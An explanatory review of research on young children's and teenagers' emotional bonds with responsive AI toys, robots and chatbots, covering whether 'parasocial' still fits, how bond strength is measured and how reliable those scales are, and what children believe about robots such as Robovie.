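# Parasocial bonds between children and responsive AI characters

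## From television characters to characters that respond

A parasocial relationship is an emotional bond with a character that continues between encounters and that the character cannot share. Children form such bonds with puppets, cartoon animals, television presenters and video game heroes. For most of the time researchers have studied these bonds, the characters were recordings, the same for every child who watched. Toys, robots and chatbots can now answer the child who is speaking, and some draw on earlier conversations or produce sentences about having feelings.

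The term "parasocial" goes back to Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl, two American social scientists who wrote about mainly adult mass-media audiences in the journal *Psychiatry* in 1956. Performers at the time greeted the camera, winked at it and paused for an answer, and viewers at home often behaved as if someone had spoken to them. According to Hippel's *Parasoziale Interaktion* (2003), Horton and Wohl proposed studying what viewers do in front of the set in connection with ordinary social interaction.

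### One child and one character

The heroine of the preschool series *Dora the Explorer* looks out of the screen and asks viewers for help. When Dora asks where the bridge is, a four-year-old watching at home points and shouts, and Dora thanks her. This is a parasocial interaction, a single exchange in which a viewer responds to a character as if it were a social partner. It ends by the time the episode does. A parasocial relationship continues after the television is off, as when the child wants a chair for Dora at supper or asks whether Dora minds the dark. Either can occur without the other. Many children shout answers at a character they would not miss, and a child may love a cartoon dog that never addresses the audience.

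Researchers often describe the bond as an attachment, which has a stricter meaning in psychology than fondness. John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, used the word for an inborn system, activated by fear or discomfort, that leads an infant to seek the adult who usually protects her. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four signs of attachment: the child stays close to the figure, protests or grieves when it is gone for long, goes to it for comfort when upset (its role as a "safe haven"), and explores more boldly with its support (its role as a "secure base").

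A bond with a television character can show some of this. A child may want Dora on the pillow, calm down once an episode starts, and cry when the series disappears. But Dora cannot protect the child. An attachment figure notices that the child is frightened and comes, and over months the child learns to count on that. Dora cannot notice anything, so the child has to seek out any comfort she provides. De Freitas does extend attachment to celebrities and objects, and reports that people rely on such substitutes more when those close to them prove unreliable, but the research behind the argument comes mostly from adults. In the same paper's comparison of attachment targets, objects offer availability on demand and celebrities offer the appearance of an inner life. A plush Dora gives a small child a bit of each, which may be one reason toys matter in the best-known account of how these bonds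 form.

That account dates from 2014 and comes from Bond and Calvert, a communication researcher and a psychologist. They asked parents of children aged eight and under to fill in an online questionnaire about the child's favourite media character. The parents' answers about the bond had three strands: how far the child treats the character as a person, how real the character seems to her, and how much comfort she takes from it. (Bond and Calvert label the comfort strand "attachment", so in their work the word means a parent's impression and not Bowlby's whole system.) Four things went with a stronger bond:

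- The caregiver encouraged it, as a parent does who asks what Dora would think of the broccoli.
- The child played with toys of the character.
- The child saw the character again and again.
- The child had parasocial interactions with the character, such as answering its questions aloud.

In the model, these four factors contribute to the bond, but a single questionnaire cannot establish that direction. A child who already adores Dora will ask for the doll and the repeats, and her parents will probably agree. The answers also reflect what parents perceive, which may differ from what the child feels. Still, the four factors are plausible, and nothing about them is sinister. Bond, Dill-Shackleford and colleagues (2024), in *Parasocial relationships in children and teens*, regard such bonds as generally normal and adaptive, with possible benefits ranging from school readiness to well-being.

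Answering aloud depends on a piece of scripting, pseudo-conversation. The character asks a question, the soundtrack leaves a gap of a few seconds, and the character carries on as though it had heard the right answer. Horton and Wohl called the television of their own day a "simulacrum of conversational give and take". The gap has the same length for every child, and the praise arrives whether she said "bridge", said "banana" or had left the room. (Learning researchers have since used that fixed gap as a comparison for characters that really reply.)

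Video game characters responded to children's actions long before toys contained language models. When a child plays as a character, it jumps because she pressed the button, so she probably has no separate character to befriend. She may instead feel that she is the character, which psychologists call identification. When she plays alongside a character, such as a companion who follows her through a forest and shouts warnings, that character is separate from her, and its behaviour depends on hers. In most such games, the developers wrote the warnings in advance. A few games focus on the bond between player and character. *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial* (Maeda and Quan-Haase, 2024) cites research on LovePlus, a dating simulation, in which adult male players reported that the game's characters made them feel affirmed.

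### The kinds of responsive character

A responsive character is a toy, robot, screen figure or chatbot persona whose replies depend on what the child says or does. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri were the first of the five main kinds to reach ordinary homes. By 2020, 41% of homes surveyed by the American children's media organisation Common Sense Media had a smart speaker, according to *Children & Artificial Intelligence*, a review by the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. An assistant has a name and a voice but little backstory. In one home study described in the review, five- and six-year-olds mostly asked their assistants about science and technology, culture, or practical matters like the weather.

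Social robots also have a body that can turn towards the child, gesture or follow her around. In laboratories, a hidden person often operates the robot while the child believes it acts by itself. Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz study. The method also works for screen characters. The Digital Wellness Lab describes a responsive Dora that played a number game with children aged four to six, with a researcher supplying replies that fitted what each child had said. More recent screen characters work without an operator. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) describes Fluffo, an animated red panda that greeted each child by name and made up stories with children. GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, generated Fluffo's lines.

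A generative AI toy puts the same technology inside a plush animal or a plastic figure. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes products such as Curio, Miko and Chatty Bear as sharing open-ended spoken dialogue, personalised replies and some memory across conversations. The makers advertise them as "screen-free" companions. Mattel's earlier Hello Barbie also had speech recognition, but it used a much narrower, task-specific kind of AI. The new toys run on language models similar to those in chatbots for adults and share their faults, including inaccuracy and the occasional unsuitable remark.

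Companion chatbots run mostly on phones and computers. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) define AI companions as conversational systems designed to sustain an ongoing social relationship. A user may treat one as a friend, a mentor, a romantic partner or a listener. Among children, the users are mostly adolescents. In a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, cited by De Freitas, 72% had used an AI companion at least once by spring 2025, and 13% used one daily. Studies of young children mostly concern toys, robots, assistants and screen figures, while studies of adolescents mostly concern chatbots, and a finding about one group often has no counterpart in the other.

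### One sentence through a toy

When a six-year-old asks her plush rocket, "Why do dogs sniff everything?", a microphone in the toy turns the sound into a digital signal. Many toys send that signal, or data derived from it, to a company's servers. Gupta and Hsu (2026), in *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices*, designed a system for a children's toy that runs entirely on a small computer inside the toy, partly so that the child's conversations never leave it.

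Speech recognition software then converts the signal into text. The language model in this kind of system receives only the text, so a wobble in the child's voice or a giggle is usually lost. If the software mistakes "dogs" for "docks", the rest of the system will respond to the wrong question.

Next, a program assembles the prompt, which is the full text the language model receives. The child's sentence is a small part of it. Standing instructions, called the "system prompt", come before the sentence and might specify that the speaker is a cheerful rocket, that the listener is six and that answers should be short. The program also adds the last few turns of the conversation and, in toys with a memory, stored notes about the child. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes ToyTalk, a system in which children write the character description themselves and the software inserts it into the system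 prompt. ToyTalk displays a photograph of the toy on the screen, but the model receives the written description, not the photograph.

The language model now computes which word fragment is likely to come next, given all the text so far. It adds a fragment, then repeats the calculation with the longer text until the reply is complete. A speech synthesiser turns the reply into sound, and the rocket's loudspeaker plays it.

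A contingent reply is prompt and fits what the child has just said, but on cheap hardware these two requirements conflict. Gupta and Hsu cite an average response time of about a quarter of a second between English speakers. On their small computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, the language model could begin replying after about two seconds only if the prompt stayed under roughly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With 2,500 tokens, the wait grew to about five seconds. So the more of the conversation the designers put into the prompt, the longer the child waits. A toy connected to large servers avoids most of that limit, though it depends on the network.

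Commercial toys may not always manage this in practice. Dangol and colleagues gave three Curio toys to eight children aged 6 to 11 in two play sessions in October 2025. Conversations often broke down, and instead of giving up, the children tested and provoked the toys. The sample was small and unusual, since the children already belonged to a university design group, but the sessions are a useful corrective to the toys' advertising.

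Generative AI also changes who is responsible for a character's words. A scriptwriter chose every line Dora speaks, and an editor could check it. The makers of a generative AI toy choose its model and instructions and can add filters, but they do not know in advance what the toy will say to a child.

### Does "parasocial" still fit?

In *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026) describe two children, aged five and six, who named an AI toy Gremmy, tied a bow round its ear, put it to bed among the stuffed animals and came back to it throughout the day. A child in 1990 might have done the same with a teddy bear, but Gremmy replied, and one of the children later mentioned something she had learned from it. Shah and Murphy-Reuter conclude that the interaction is no longer one-sided. If so, "parasocial", which describes one-sided relationships,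 may not be the right word for it.

*Ghosting the Machine* (Banks, 2026) argues that researchers should stop calling bonds with conversational systems parasocial. Horton and Wohl described the parasocial encounter as "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". Dora on television fits every part of that description. Banks argues that a conversational system fits none of it, because each turn depends on the one before, both parties steer, and many systems adapt to the user over time. In this view, reciprocity is an exchange in which each side's contribution depends on the other's, and it requires no feelings or intentions. Many chatbots cannot avoid reciprocity in this sense because they are designed to respond to whatever the user types.

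Defenders of the word care less about the exchange than about what stands at the far end of it. For Maeda and Quan-Haase, a chat with a chatbot is really two lines of one-way communication, one of which is a series of statistical functions, because the chatbot has no grasp of the situation that the words refer to. Borges and Gill (2026), in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, keep the term "deliberately and without apology". Their main case is Liv, an agent that Borges built on Anthropic's Claude model and added to group chats with friends. One of the friends was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photograph of her baby. She had granted Liv the standing of a friend, and Liv could grant her nothing in return, which to Borges and Gill is the old parasocial pattern with better technology. (This is evidence from adults, and thin: two months of one builder's experience and twelve interviews.)

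Banks replies that unequal relationships, such as those between parent and child, are still social, and that people also read thoughts and feelings into their dogs without anyone calling it parasocial. The dog seems a poor example, however. People disagree about how much a dog understands, but hardly anyone doubts that it can be hungry, or that a week of neglect would be bad for it. A child who feeds a dog is meeting a need that exists whether or not she imagines it. Shah and Murphy-Reuter make a similar argument about children's development, that a conversational agent has no needs or hurt feelings of its own, so a child has nothing to negotiate with it and nobody to make up with. The only need in their story arose when Gremmy's battery ran down. Gremmy instructed the five-year-old to find a charger, and the child began searching the house.

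Banks's claim about mutual development also looks weaker given how such systems work. The child develops through the relationship, but a conversation changes only the stored notes and user profile in Gupta and Hsu's system, not the language model. Banks would reply that no one can inspect another mind, and that ruling machines out of social life in advance treats a philosophical position as a fact. That is a reasonable caution about machines in general, but it gives no positive reason to think that a plush rocket shares the bond.

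Researchers have not settled whether interaction with AI characters is parasocial. Liu (2025) reviewed the research in *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?* and found a tendency to mistake parasocial interaction for reciprocal interaction now that the systems are so interactive. Researchers on both sides cite this review. Namvarpour and colleagues also found no agreed category, and propose asking what makes a companion feel reciprocal. They name three properties: it responds in the moment, it carries something over from earlier conversations, and it seems to be someone. They studied 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model classified as probably written by teenagers, but nobody verified the writers' ages. Their scheme is still useful because it shows how little of this a television character had. Dora seemed to be someone, but she did not respond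 to viewers, and any shared past existed only in the child's mind.

Separating the interaction from the relationship resolves much of the disagreement. Banks has the better case about the interaction, because a character that replies to what the child says or does makes the exchange two-way, which a television script cannot do. Borges and Gill seem right about the relationship, because only the child carries it on after the toy is switched off. Researchers who work with children still mostly use both terms. In *Recently Completed Surveys*, the Children's Digital Media Center at Georgetown University applies "parasocial interaction" to young children's talk with voice assistants and "parasocial relationship" to their feelings for them. Common usage also extends "parasocial" to AI. Cambridge Dictionary made it the word of the year for 2025, with a definition that covers artificial intelligence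 alongside celebrities and fictional characters.

One of Banks's objections holds whichever label researchers use. Researchers who assume the bond is one-sided will tend not to ask about things that happen only in a two-way exchange, such as how trust recovers after a bad reply or who sets the limits of the conversation.

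## How the strength of a child's bond is measured

Researchers cannot observe a bond directly, so they infer its strength from a parent's reports, the child's answers or the child's behavior. They designed many of their instruments for characters that could not reply. How far to trust a score depends on its reliability and validity. A reliable instrument gives a child about the same score if she answers a slightly different set of questions or answers again a few days later. A valid instrument measures the bond rather than the child's mood or her parent's opinion of television.

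### Asking the parents

Two-year-olds cannot fill in a survey, so many studies ask a parent instead. Researchers group the survey questions using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds questions whose answers rise and fall together. If parents who report that a character comforts their child also tend to report that the child treats it as a friend, the researchers group those two questions and name the group.

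The groups have shifted a little from survey to survey. In 2014, Bond and Calvert found personification, social realism and attachment. In a later parent survey, reported in *Young Children's Mathematical Learning From Intelligent Characters* (Calvert, Putnam and colleagues, 2020), attachment and personification merged and a new group, humanlike needs, appeared. A child who thinks that Dora gets hungry or tired would score high on humanlike needs. Social realism, or how real the character seems to the child, stayed separate. Together, the three groups accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in the parents' answers, and the rest was specific to single questions or due to chance.

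A child's score at four also does not measure quite the same thing as a score at seven. In *Parents' Perceptions of Their Children's Parasocial Relationships*, Aguiar, Richards and colleagues (2019) went back to 156 parents after three years, when the children were about six to eight. The same three groups emerged, along with a fourth, "character qualities", which Aguiar and colleagues connect with how real friendships change at that age. A rise or fall in scores between four and seven is therefore hard to interpret.

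Hoffman, Owen and Calvert (2021) applied the method to voice assistants in *Parent reports of children's parasocial relationships with conversational agents*. Of the 92 parents who answered their online survey, 70 had an assistant, and the factor analysis used data on 58 children aged 3 to 10. The analysis produced the same three groups as in 2014: attachment, personification and social realism. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that children treat assistants as humanlike beings with feelings, and that children have feelings for them.

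Fifty-eight children is a small sample to support these findings, and their ages range widely, from 3 to 10. *Ask Me Anything* (2025), a study of a chatbot for children, summarises parent reports, apparently from the same survey, as showing that younger children personify conversational agents more and believe more in their realism. A high personification score may therefore mostly reflect a child's young age. Hoffman and colleagues also found that talking to the assistant and being attached to it were related in both directions, but their survey, like Bond and Calvert's, cannot show which came first.

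A parent's own views may affect the answers too. In a survey by the Digital Wellness Lab, children who showed signs of a parasocial relationship with a voice assistant tended to have parents with a more positive view of its effects on learning. Enthusiastic parents may encourage the bond, as Bond and Calvert's model would predict, or they may just be quicker to see one.

### Asking the child

In 2017 Richards and Calvert published an interview for children aged two to six. Each child named a favourite character and answered questions about it, and the answers fell into groups much like those found for parents: attachment and friendship, social realism, and humanlike needs. Only attachment and friendship had acceptable internal consistency, the degree to which a child's answers within a group agree with one another. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1, and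 researchers often treat 0.70 as the minimum for adding the answers into one score.

The interview's questions about affection work with preschoolers, but its questions about realness and needs are less reliable. Those questions matter more with a toy that produces sentences about being tired. Children's answers about realness became more consistent with age, but not enough to reach the usual minimum.

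Calvert and colleagues used the attachment and friendship questions in three experiments on arithmetic, with an animated Dora whose replies came from a hidden operator. The scale's four items cover whether Dora is trustworthy, is cute, is a friend and makes the child feel safe. The trust item begins "Do you believe what Dora tells you" and has five possible answers, from all of the time to not at all. The child answers aloud or touches one of five yellow smiley faces, which are larger and have wider smiles for higher ratings. The scale's alpha is 0.70 for children aged four to six.

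Suppose a five-year-old gives Dora a 5 for trust, a 4 for safety, a 3 for cuteness and a 4 for friendship. Her score is the average, 4.0. To find out how precise that is, one needs the standard error of measurement, which is the typical distance between a child's observed score and the score she would get if the scale had no random error:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

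In the first Dora study, the standard deviation was 1.02, so the standard error is 1.02 × √0.30, or about 0.56. Doubling it gives the conventional 95% range of roughly 1.1 points either way, so the girl's underlying score could plausibly lie anywhere from 2.9 to the top of the scale. The average in that study was 3.63, so it is not clear that she is fonder of Dora than most of the other children were.

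Comparing two scores from the same child is less reliable than interpreting one, because both contain error. The standard error of the difference is 0.56 × √2, or about 0.79, so a change of less than a point and a half could easily be noise. The scale spans only four points, so it cannot reliably detect most of the changes a parent or clinician would look for. The calculation also understates the error, because alpha measures only inconsistency between questions at one sitting. It does not capture how the girl's answers might have differed on a day when she had not just argued about shoes.

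Averages over many children are much steadier than a single child's score. With 50 children, as in the first Dora study, the standard error of the group average is about 0.14. The scale can therefore show that children with stronger bonds tend to learn differently from children with weaker ones, and still be nearly useless for deciding whether a particular child's bond is strong.

Calvert and colleagues also asked the parents how much their child liked Dora, from one to five. Parents' ratings correlated with children's own scores at 0.32 in the first study and 0.23 in the second, which means the two measures shared about 10% and 5% of their variance. Calvert and colleagues treat this as further validation of the child scale. The correlations are probably not due to chance, but they are far too weak for a parent's rating to replace the child's. Random error in the child scale explains little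 of the disagreement, since correcting for its alpha of 0.70 raises the larger correlation only to about 0.38.

Some of the disagreement may come from the questions, because liking Dora and trusting her are different things, and some probably comes from what parents notice. When Richards and Calvert compared parents' surveys with children's interviews, only about a third of the parents and children had reported on the same favourite character. In the first Dora study, no parent named Dora as the favourite, yet the children's average score was above the middle of the scale. Children can probably be quite attached to a character who is not their favourite, and small children probably also like touching big smiles, which would raise their scores.

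### Tasks for children who know a robot

In *Measuring Young Children's Long-Term Relationships with Social Robots*, Kory Westlund, Park and colleagues (2018) looked for ways to measure bonds that develop over weeks in children who may not yet read. They tried four tasks with 44 children, nearly all five or six years old, at three Boston-area schools. Each child met seven times over about two months with Tega, a soft red and blue robot that ran without a hidden operator. Tega told stories and the child retold them. The children did the tasks near the beginning of this period and again near the end.

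In the first task, the child looks at seven pairs of circles, each overlapping more than the last, and points to the pair that best describes her relationship with someone else. The task comes from research on adults, where psychologists call it Inclusion of Other in the Self. Each child chose circles for five figures, and the averages, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

| Figure the child rated | After the first session | After the last session |
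|---|---|---|
| A parent | 4.84 | 5.24 |
| Best friend | 4.82 | 5.03 |
| Pet or favourite toy | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Tega | 4.55 | 5.10 |
| A film villain the child dislikes | 1.81 | 1.77 |

Including the villain was useful because his low ratings show that the children understood the circles. By the end, Tega's rating matched the best friend's. The ratings of parents, friends and pets also rose, however, and Kory Westlund and colleagues point out that the children may have understood the circles better the second time. Tega's rating rose the most of the five, but the increase was not statistically significant.

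The task had a reported alpha of 0.74 at the start and 0.68 at the end. Alpha here measures agreement among five questions about five different relationships, so these values show that a child who points to heavily overlapping circles for her mother tends to do the same for the robot. They do not show that her answer about the robot, which is the one of interest, is reliable.

The second task, the Social-Relational Interview, asks how the child thinks the robot feels. Two of the seven questions are about whether unkind treatment or a lack of friends would upset Tega. Three more cover whether the robot would help a child, cheer one up or want to share a secret. The remaining questions are whether Tega really wants friends and really likes the child, or is just pretending. Each yes scores 2 points, each maybe 1 and each no 0, for a maximum of 14. Alpha was 0.70 at the start and 0.73 at the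 end.

The secrets question caused trouble, because some children answered with a rule about secrets instead of an opinion about Tega. One explained that her teacher did not want children telling secrets. Two others answered that the robot would not help because it had no legs and could not move, but when the researchers asked further, both decided that it would help if the situation did not require moving. (That detail is a good argument for asking small children why. Without the follow-up question, both would have gone down as children who saw the robot as unhelpful.)

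The group's average total barely changed, from 10.8 to 10.6. Yet a child's first total was practically no help in predicting her last, with a correlation of 0.05 between the two. Kory Westlund and colleagues regard this as reasonable, since they expected children to change their opinion of the robot over two months. They may be right, but noise would also produce a low correlation, and there is no way to distinguish it from real change in the study's data. Retesting some of the children after a day or two would have made that possible.

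Answers to separate questions are sometimes more informative than the total score. After two months, the children were less inclined to say that Tega really liked them, and the average fell from 1.76 to 1.37 out of 2. Their own closeness to Tega had, if anything, increased. A single bond score combining the two would have shown little change.

The other two tasks rely on what children say with little or no prompting. In one, a puppet asks the child to help it learn about people and robots, and the child describes her best friend and then Tega. At the start, the children used an average of 43 words to describe the friend and 26 to describe the robot. By the end, the averages were 39 and 36. In the other task, Tega makes a small confession, such as having forgotten the words of a song, and asks what the child is not so good at. The researchers count the pieces of information she discloses.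 The average rose from 1.1 to 1.6, though by then the children had heard the questions before. When the robot paused to invite confidences, the children mostly asked whether it was broken, and they often answered "Can you tell me…?" with "yes".

*Measuring Children's Long-Term Relationships with Social Robots*, an earlier report on the same pilot, lists further possible measures. Two are whether a child begins to borrow the robot's phrases and how near the child likes to be to it. The most interesting is a staged quarrel, in which the robot disagrees with the child about who goes first or who gets which sticker, since children tend to settle disputes more evenly with friends than with other classmates. Because a quarrel requires two sides, this test could also capture some of what Banks thinks researchers overlook when they assume the bond is one-sided.

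Kory-Westlund and Breazeal later added a picture-sorting task and a questionnaire on social acceptance for ages four to seven. *Assessing Children's Perceptions and Acceptance of A Social Robot* (2019) reports good reliability for both, but they measure how humanlike a robot seems and whether children accept it, and a child can accept a robot without having any particular feeling for it. For primary-school children, van Straten and colleagues developed separate self-report scales for closeness to a robot, trust in it and perceived support from it. Separate scales make sense because a nine-year-old may completely trust what a robot tells him about volcanoes without feeling close to it.

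Teenagers can use ordinary rating scales. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents read two chatbot conversations in random order, one in a relational style (affectionate first-person talk that promises support) and one in a transparent style (supportive talk that presents the speaker as an AI without feelings). After each, they rated the chatbot on anthropomorphism, likability, trust, emotional closeness and helpfulness, and at the end they chose the one they would prefer to use. The survey took about 15 minutes. This is a sound way to compare two styles of talk, because everybody reads the same words. But "emotional closeness" here is a first impression of a chatbot talking to somebody else, so it is not comparable to the closeness that five-year-olds reported after two months with Tega.

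### Do the measures suit a character that replies?

*Are Measures of Children's Parasocial Relationships Ready for Conversational AI?* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2025) reviews the instruments used to measure these bonds. OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI consulting, summarizes the review in its *Enterprise AI Analysis*. According to that summary, the review covers 24 studies published between 1976 and 2024, with children from six months to 16 years old, and concludes that the existing measures are poorly suited to conversational AI. Four of the criticisms in the summary are worth checking against the instruments themselves.

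The first problem is that about half of the studies relied on parents. The Dora correlations support this concern, which is probably greater with responsive characters. A parent can hear *Dora the Explorer* from the next room and knows the episodes well. She doesn't know what a plush rocket said to her child in bed, and she knows even less about a fifteen-year-old's chats. Interviewing the youngest children doesn't work very well either. Two of the three parts of Richards and Calvert's interview were too inconsistent to use on their own, and a six-month-old can't be interviewed at all. Watching toddlers play is probably a better substitute.

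The complaint about realism is that studies use the word in two senses. Some classify the character, for instance as animated or live-action, while others ask what the child believes about it. A child may think that a cartoon panda is real or that a filmed actor is made up, so results from the two kinds of study cannot be combined. Conversation makes a child's answer harder to interpret. Gremmy, the AI toy that Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe, was a real object that gave real answers in an invented personality. A child who says that Gremmy is real may mean the object, the answers or the personality, and a child who says that it is not may still be happy to go on pretending. Banks similarly objects that people now use "parasocial" loosely to mean "unreal".

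Follow-up questions can reveal beliefs that a yes-or-no question about whether the character is real would miss. Blake and colleagues apparently recommend them for pretend play, and the Tega interview already included some. A child might answer that Tega would not mind having no friends, which earns zero points. If she then explained that Tega was happy playing by itself, the researchers could adjust the score, because she had credited the robot with feelings.

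The complaint about friendship is that the scales mostly cover warm feelings towards one favourite character. This is plainly true of the four Dora items. It is reasonable to ask a five-year-old whether a cartoon heroine is cute, but the question makes little sense for a sixteen-year-old's chatbot, which may play a mentor, a rival or a romantic partner. The items would also miss a child who finds a toy a bit frightening and talks to it anyway. OwnYourAI's summary mentions an early measure of "capture", or how far a programme absorbs a child, that later researchers dropped. Blake and colleagues would like more attention to that kind of emotional effect, including whether a child picks up a character's mood. A scale limited to friendship cannot measure this, and it seems a sensible addition because chatbots adjust their tone to the user.

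Some behavioural measures do exist, so the last complaint, that they are missing, is only partly right. Calvert and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which toddlers played with a toy character for three months, and the researchers judged the bond's strength by how much each child nurtured the toy. The self-disclosure task with Tega is also behavioural. The existing tasks rarely record whether a child goes to the character when she is upset, although seeking comfort is one of the four signs of attachment that De Freitas lists. It is also one of the hardest to study, because no ethics board would let researchers frighten a five-year-old to see whether she goes to the robot or her mother. Parents' diaries might be the best available compromise, though they have all the faults of parent report.

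The number of conversations does not measure the strength of a child's bond, although it is easy to obtain because a connected toy can log every exchange. According to the summary, Blake and colleagues object to studies that use the number of interactions as a measure of parasocial interaction with AI. In the first Dora study, children gave a number in reply to 93% of Dora's arithmetic questions and a sensible answer to 80% of her small talk. Any colour counted as sensible for the question about a favourite balloon colour. Raters agreed almost perfectly on this coding, but children replied to nearly everything whether they adored Dora or were lukewarm about her, because answering was part of the game. Frequent use can also be routine, as when a family asks its smart speaker about the weather every morning.

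### Why a strong bond is not dependence

The four-item scale does not measure how a child reacts when the toy is missing or whom else the child goes to, so children who behave very differently can get the same score. For example, two six-year-olds could both average 4.5 for the same plush rocket because they trust it, feel safe with it and call it a friend. One might leave it in the car for a week and be delighted when it turns up, while the other can no longer settle at night without it and has stopped telling her father about bad days at school.

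Emotional dependence means needing the character to manage one's feelings, so that going without it causes distress or other supports fall away. It can accompany a strong bond, but it can also exist without much affection. A teenager who turns to a chatbot every evening to calm down might still find it irritating and not see it as a friend, so he would score low on the friendship items. Distress alone doesn't establish dependence, because protest at separation is part of ordinary attachment. Many children cry over a lost teddy bear and forget it within days. A useful measure would have to cover how long the distress lasts, whether anyone else can comfort the child, and whether she used to go to other people more than she does now. OwnYourAI's summary mentions the Network of Relationships Inventory, an existing questionnaire that might help with the last of these, since it repeats the same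 questions for several people in a child's life.

Scales of dependence on AI come mostly from research on students. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, 20 of them on college or university students. The largest sample was 3,843 adolescents. Young children hardly feature in this literature. Almost all the studies used questionnaires, many of them written by the researchers, and only one used an observer's ratings.

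Studies meant to measure the same thing often use questions about different things. Many of the 37 studies were presented as research on "dependence" but defined it as addiction, compulsive use or overreliance, and a few did not define it. Dagnino and colleagues therefore sorted the scales by what their questions covered rather than by their labels.

Scales of AI dependence have been sorted into three groups. Scales of compulsive use measure loss of control, such as meaning to stop but carrying on. Scales of cognitive overreliance measure how far someone hands over their thinking, like a student who can no longer start an essay without a chatbot. Scales of emotional dependence measure the need for the system as comfort or company. Only this last group corresponds to the worry about the girl and her rocket. A published figure for teenage "AI dependence" could come from any of the three, so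 it may include teenagers who use a chatbot for every piece of homework but have no feelings about it.

Researchers need to be careful even when comparing the emotional scales with measures of the bond. Dagnino and colleagues found that emotional dependence was associated with loneliness, anxious attachment and a tendency to attribute human qualities to AI. But such personification already counts towards a strong bond in Bond and Calvert's questionnaire. If a study used a bond scale with personification items to predict dependence, part of any correlation might come from personification and have little to do with affection. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to score them separately. The four-item Dora scale at least makes this possible, since none of its items is about whether Dora is like a person.

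Kory Westlund and colleagues suggest that a robot that could assess its relationship with a child might detect that she had become too attached and recommend that she go to a person for help. However, they do not give a score at which a child counts as too attached, and their tasks measure closeness and friendship, not what the child does when the robot is away. The scores are also too unstable for this use. The correlation between the first and last interviews was 0.05, so a robot that picked out the highest-scoring children in October would pick out a largely different set in December.

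## What children believe the character is

A six-year-old who calls her plush rocket a friend might believe that it is alive, that it thinks, that it has feelings, or that someone could wrong it by leaving it out in the rain. She might also believe only one of these. The four properties don't always occur together, since a houseplant is alive but doesn't think, and people can wrong a newborn baby long before it can reason. Researchers often combine children's answers into a single score for anthropomorphism, the attribution of human thoughts, feelings or needs to something that is not human. A child who thinks a toy is intelligent but has no feelings can then get the same score as a child who believes the reverse.

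Research on children's beliefs about a character can show what children think, but not whether they are right. For example, a thing has moral status if how people treat it matters for the thing's own sake, and asking children cannot establish whether a robot has that status. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025), in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, set the philosophical question aside and study only what people think.

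### Robovie and the closet

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues put all four questions to the same children in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012). Ninety children, thirty each aged 9, 12 and 15, spent about 15 minutes each in a laboratory with Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. Researchers controlled the robot from out of sight (a Wizard-of-Oz study), so it could converse better than it could have unaided, and every child had nearly the same session.

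The researchers had Robovie get to know each child in small steps. It shook hands, showed the child an aquarium, talked about its interest in coral and asked for help with a ball that was in its way. When left alone with the child, it complimented her shoes but wrongly called them orange, then apologised for not seeing colours well. The two played I Spy, and Robovie asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave.

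In the next round, Robovie had to guess. A second experimenter came in and told the robot to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was unfair, since it had not had enough guesses. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and the game didn't matter to it. Robovie replied that the game did matter to it and that the remark hurt its feelings. At the closet door it said it was scared: "It's dark in there, and I'll be all by myself." The experimenter put it in anyway, and a 50-minute interview with the child began.

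The table gives the percentage of children who clearly agreed with each statement. The researchers counted hesitant or conditional answers as disagreement.

| Statement | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93 | 73 | 70 | 79 |
| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83 | 87 | 60 | 77 |
| If I were sad, I might go to Robovie for comfort | 53 | 60 | 52 | 55 |
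| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60 | 60 | 50 | 57 |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| Robovie should get paid for teaching | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| Robovie should have a vote | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |

Far fewer children thought the robot was alive than thought it had a mind. Fourteen percent called it a living being, 48% said it was not, and the remaining 38% would not choose. One child in the last group described it as "half living, half not".

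A child can object to putting Robovie in the closet without thinking that it wrongs the robot, just as she might object to throwing out an expensive computer because it is wasteful. Kahn and colleagues therefore applied a stricter test. To pass, a child had to say that putting Robovie in the closet was wrong, that it would still be wrong in a country where everybody did it, and that the reason was unfairness or harm to Robovie. On this test, 31% of the children thought the experimenter had wronged the robot. The researchers asked the same questions about a person and a broom. No child objected to putting the broom in the closet. For the person, 98% said it would be wrong, but only 74% passed the strict test. The test therefore misses some children with real moral objections, so 31% is probably an underestimate for Robovie too.

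Few children objected to anyone owning or selling the robot. They could still think it matters how the robot is treated, just as most people who buy and sell dogs think it is possible to be cruel to a dog. Kahn and colleagues also told the children a story in which aliens land on an Earth inhabited only by robots like Robovie. 63% thought it wrong for the aliens to sell the robots, and 79% thought it wrong to crush them for recycling. The researchers meant the story to remove human interests from the judgement. It may have done so, but children may also side with anyone in a story who is invaded by aliens.

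Unexpectedly, eight of the ninety children scored high on the moral questions although they mostly doubted that Robovie had a mind or would make good company. Eight children are too few to support a theory, but their answers show that a child can have moral concern for a robot without first believing that it has feelings.

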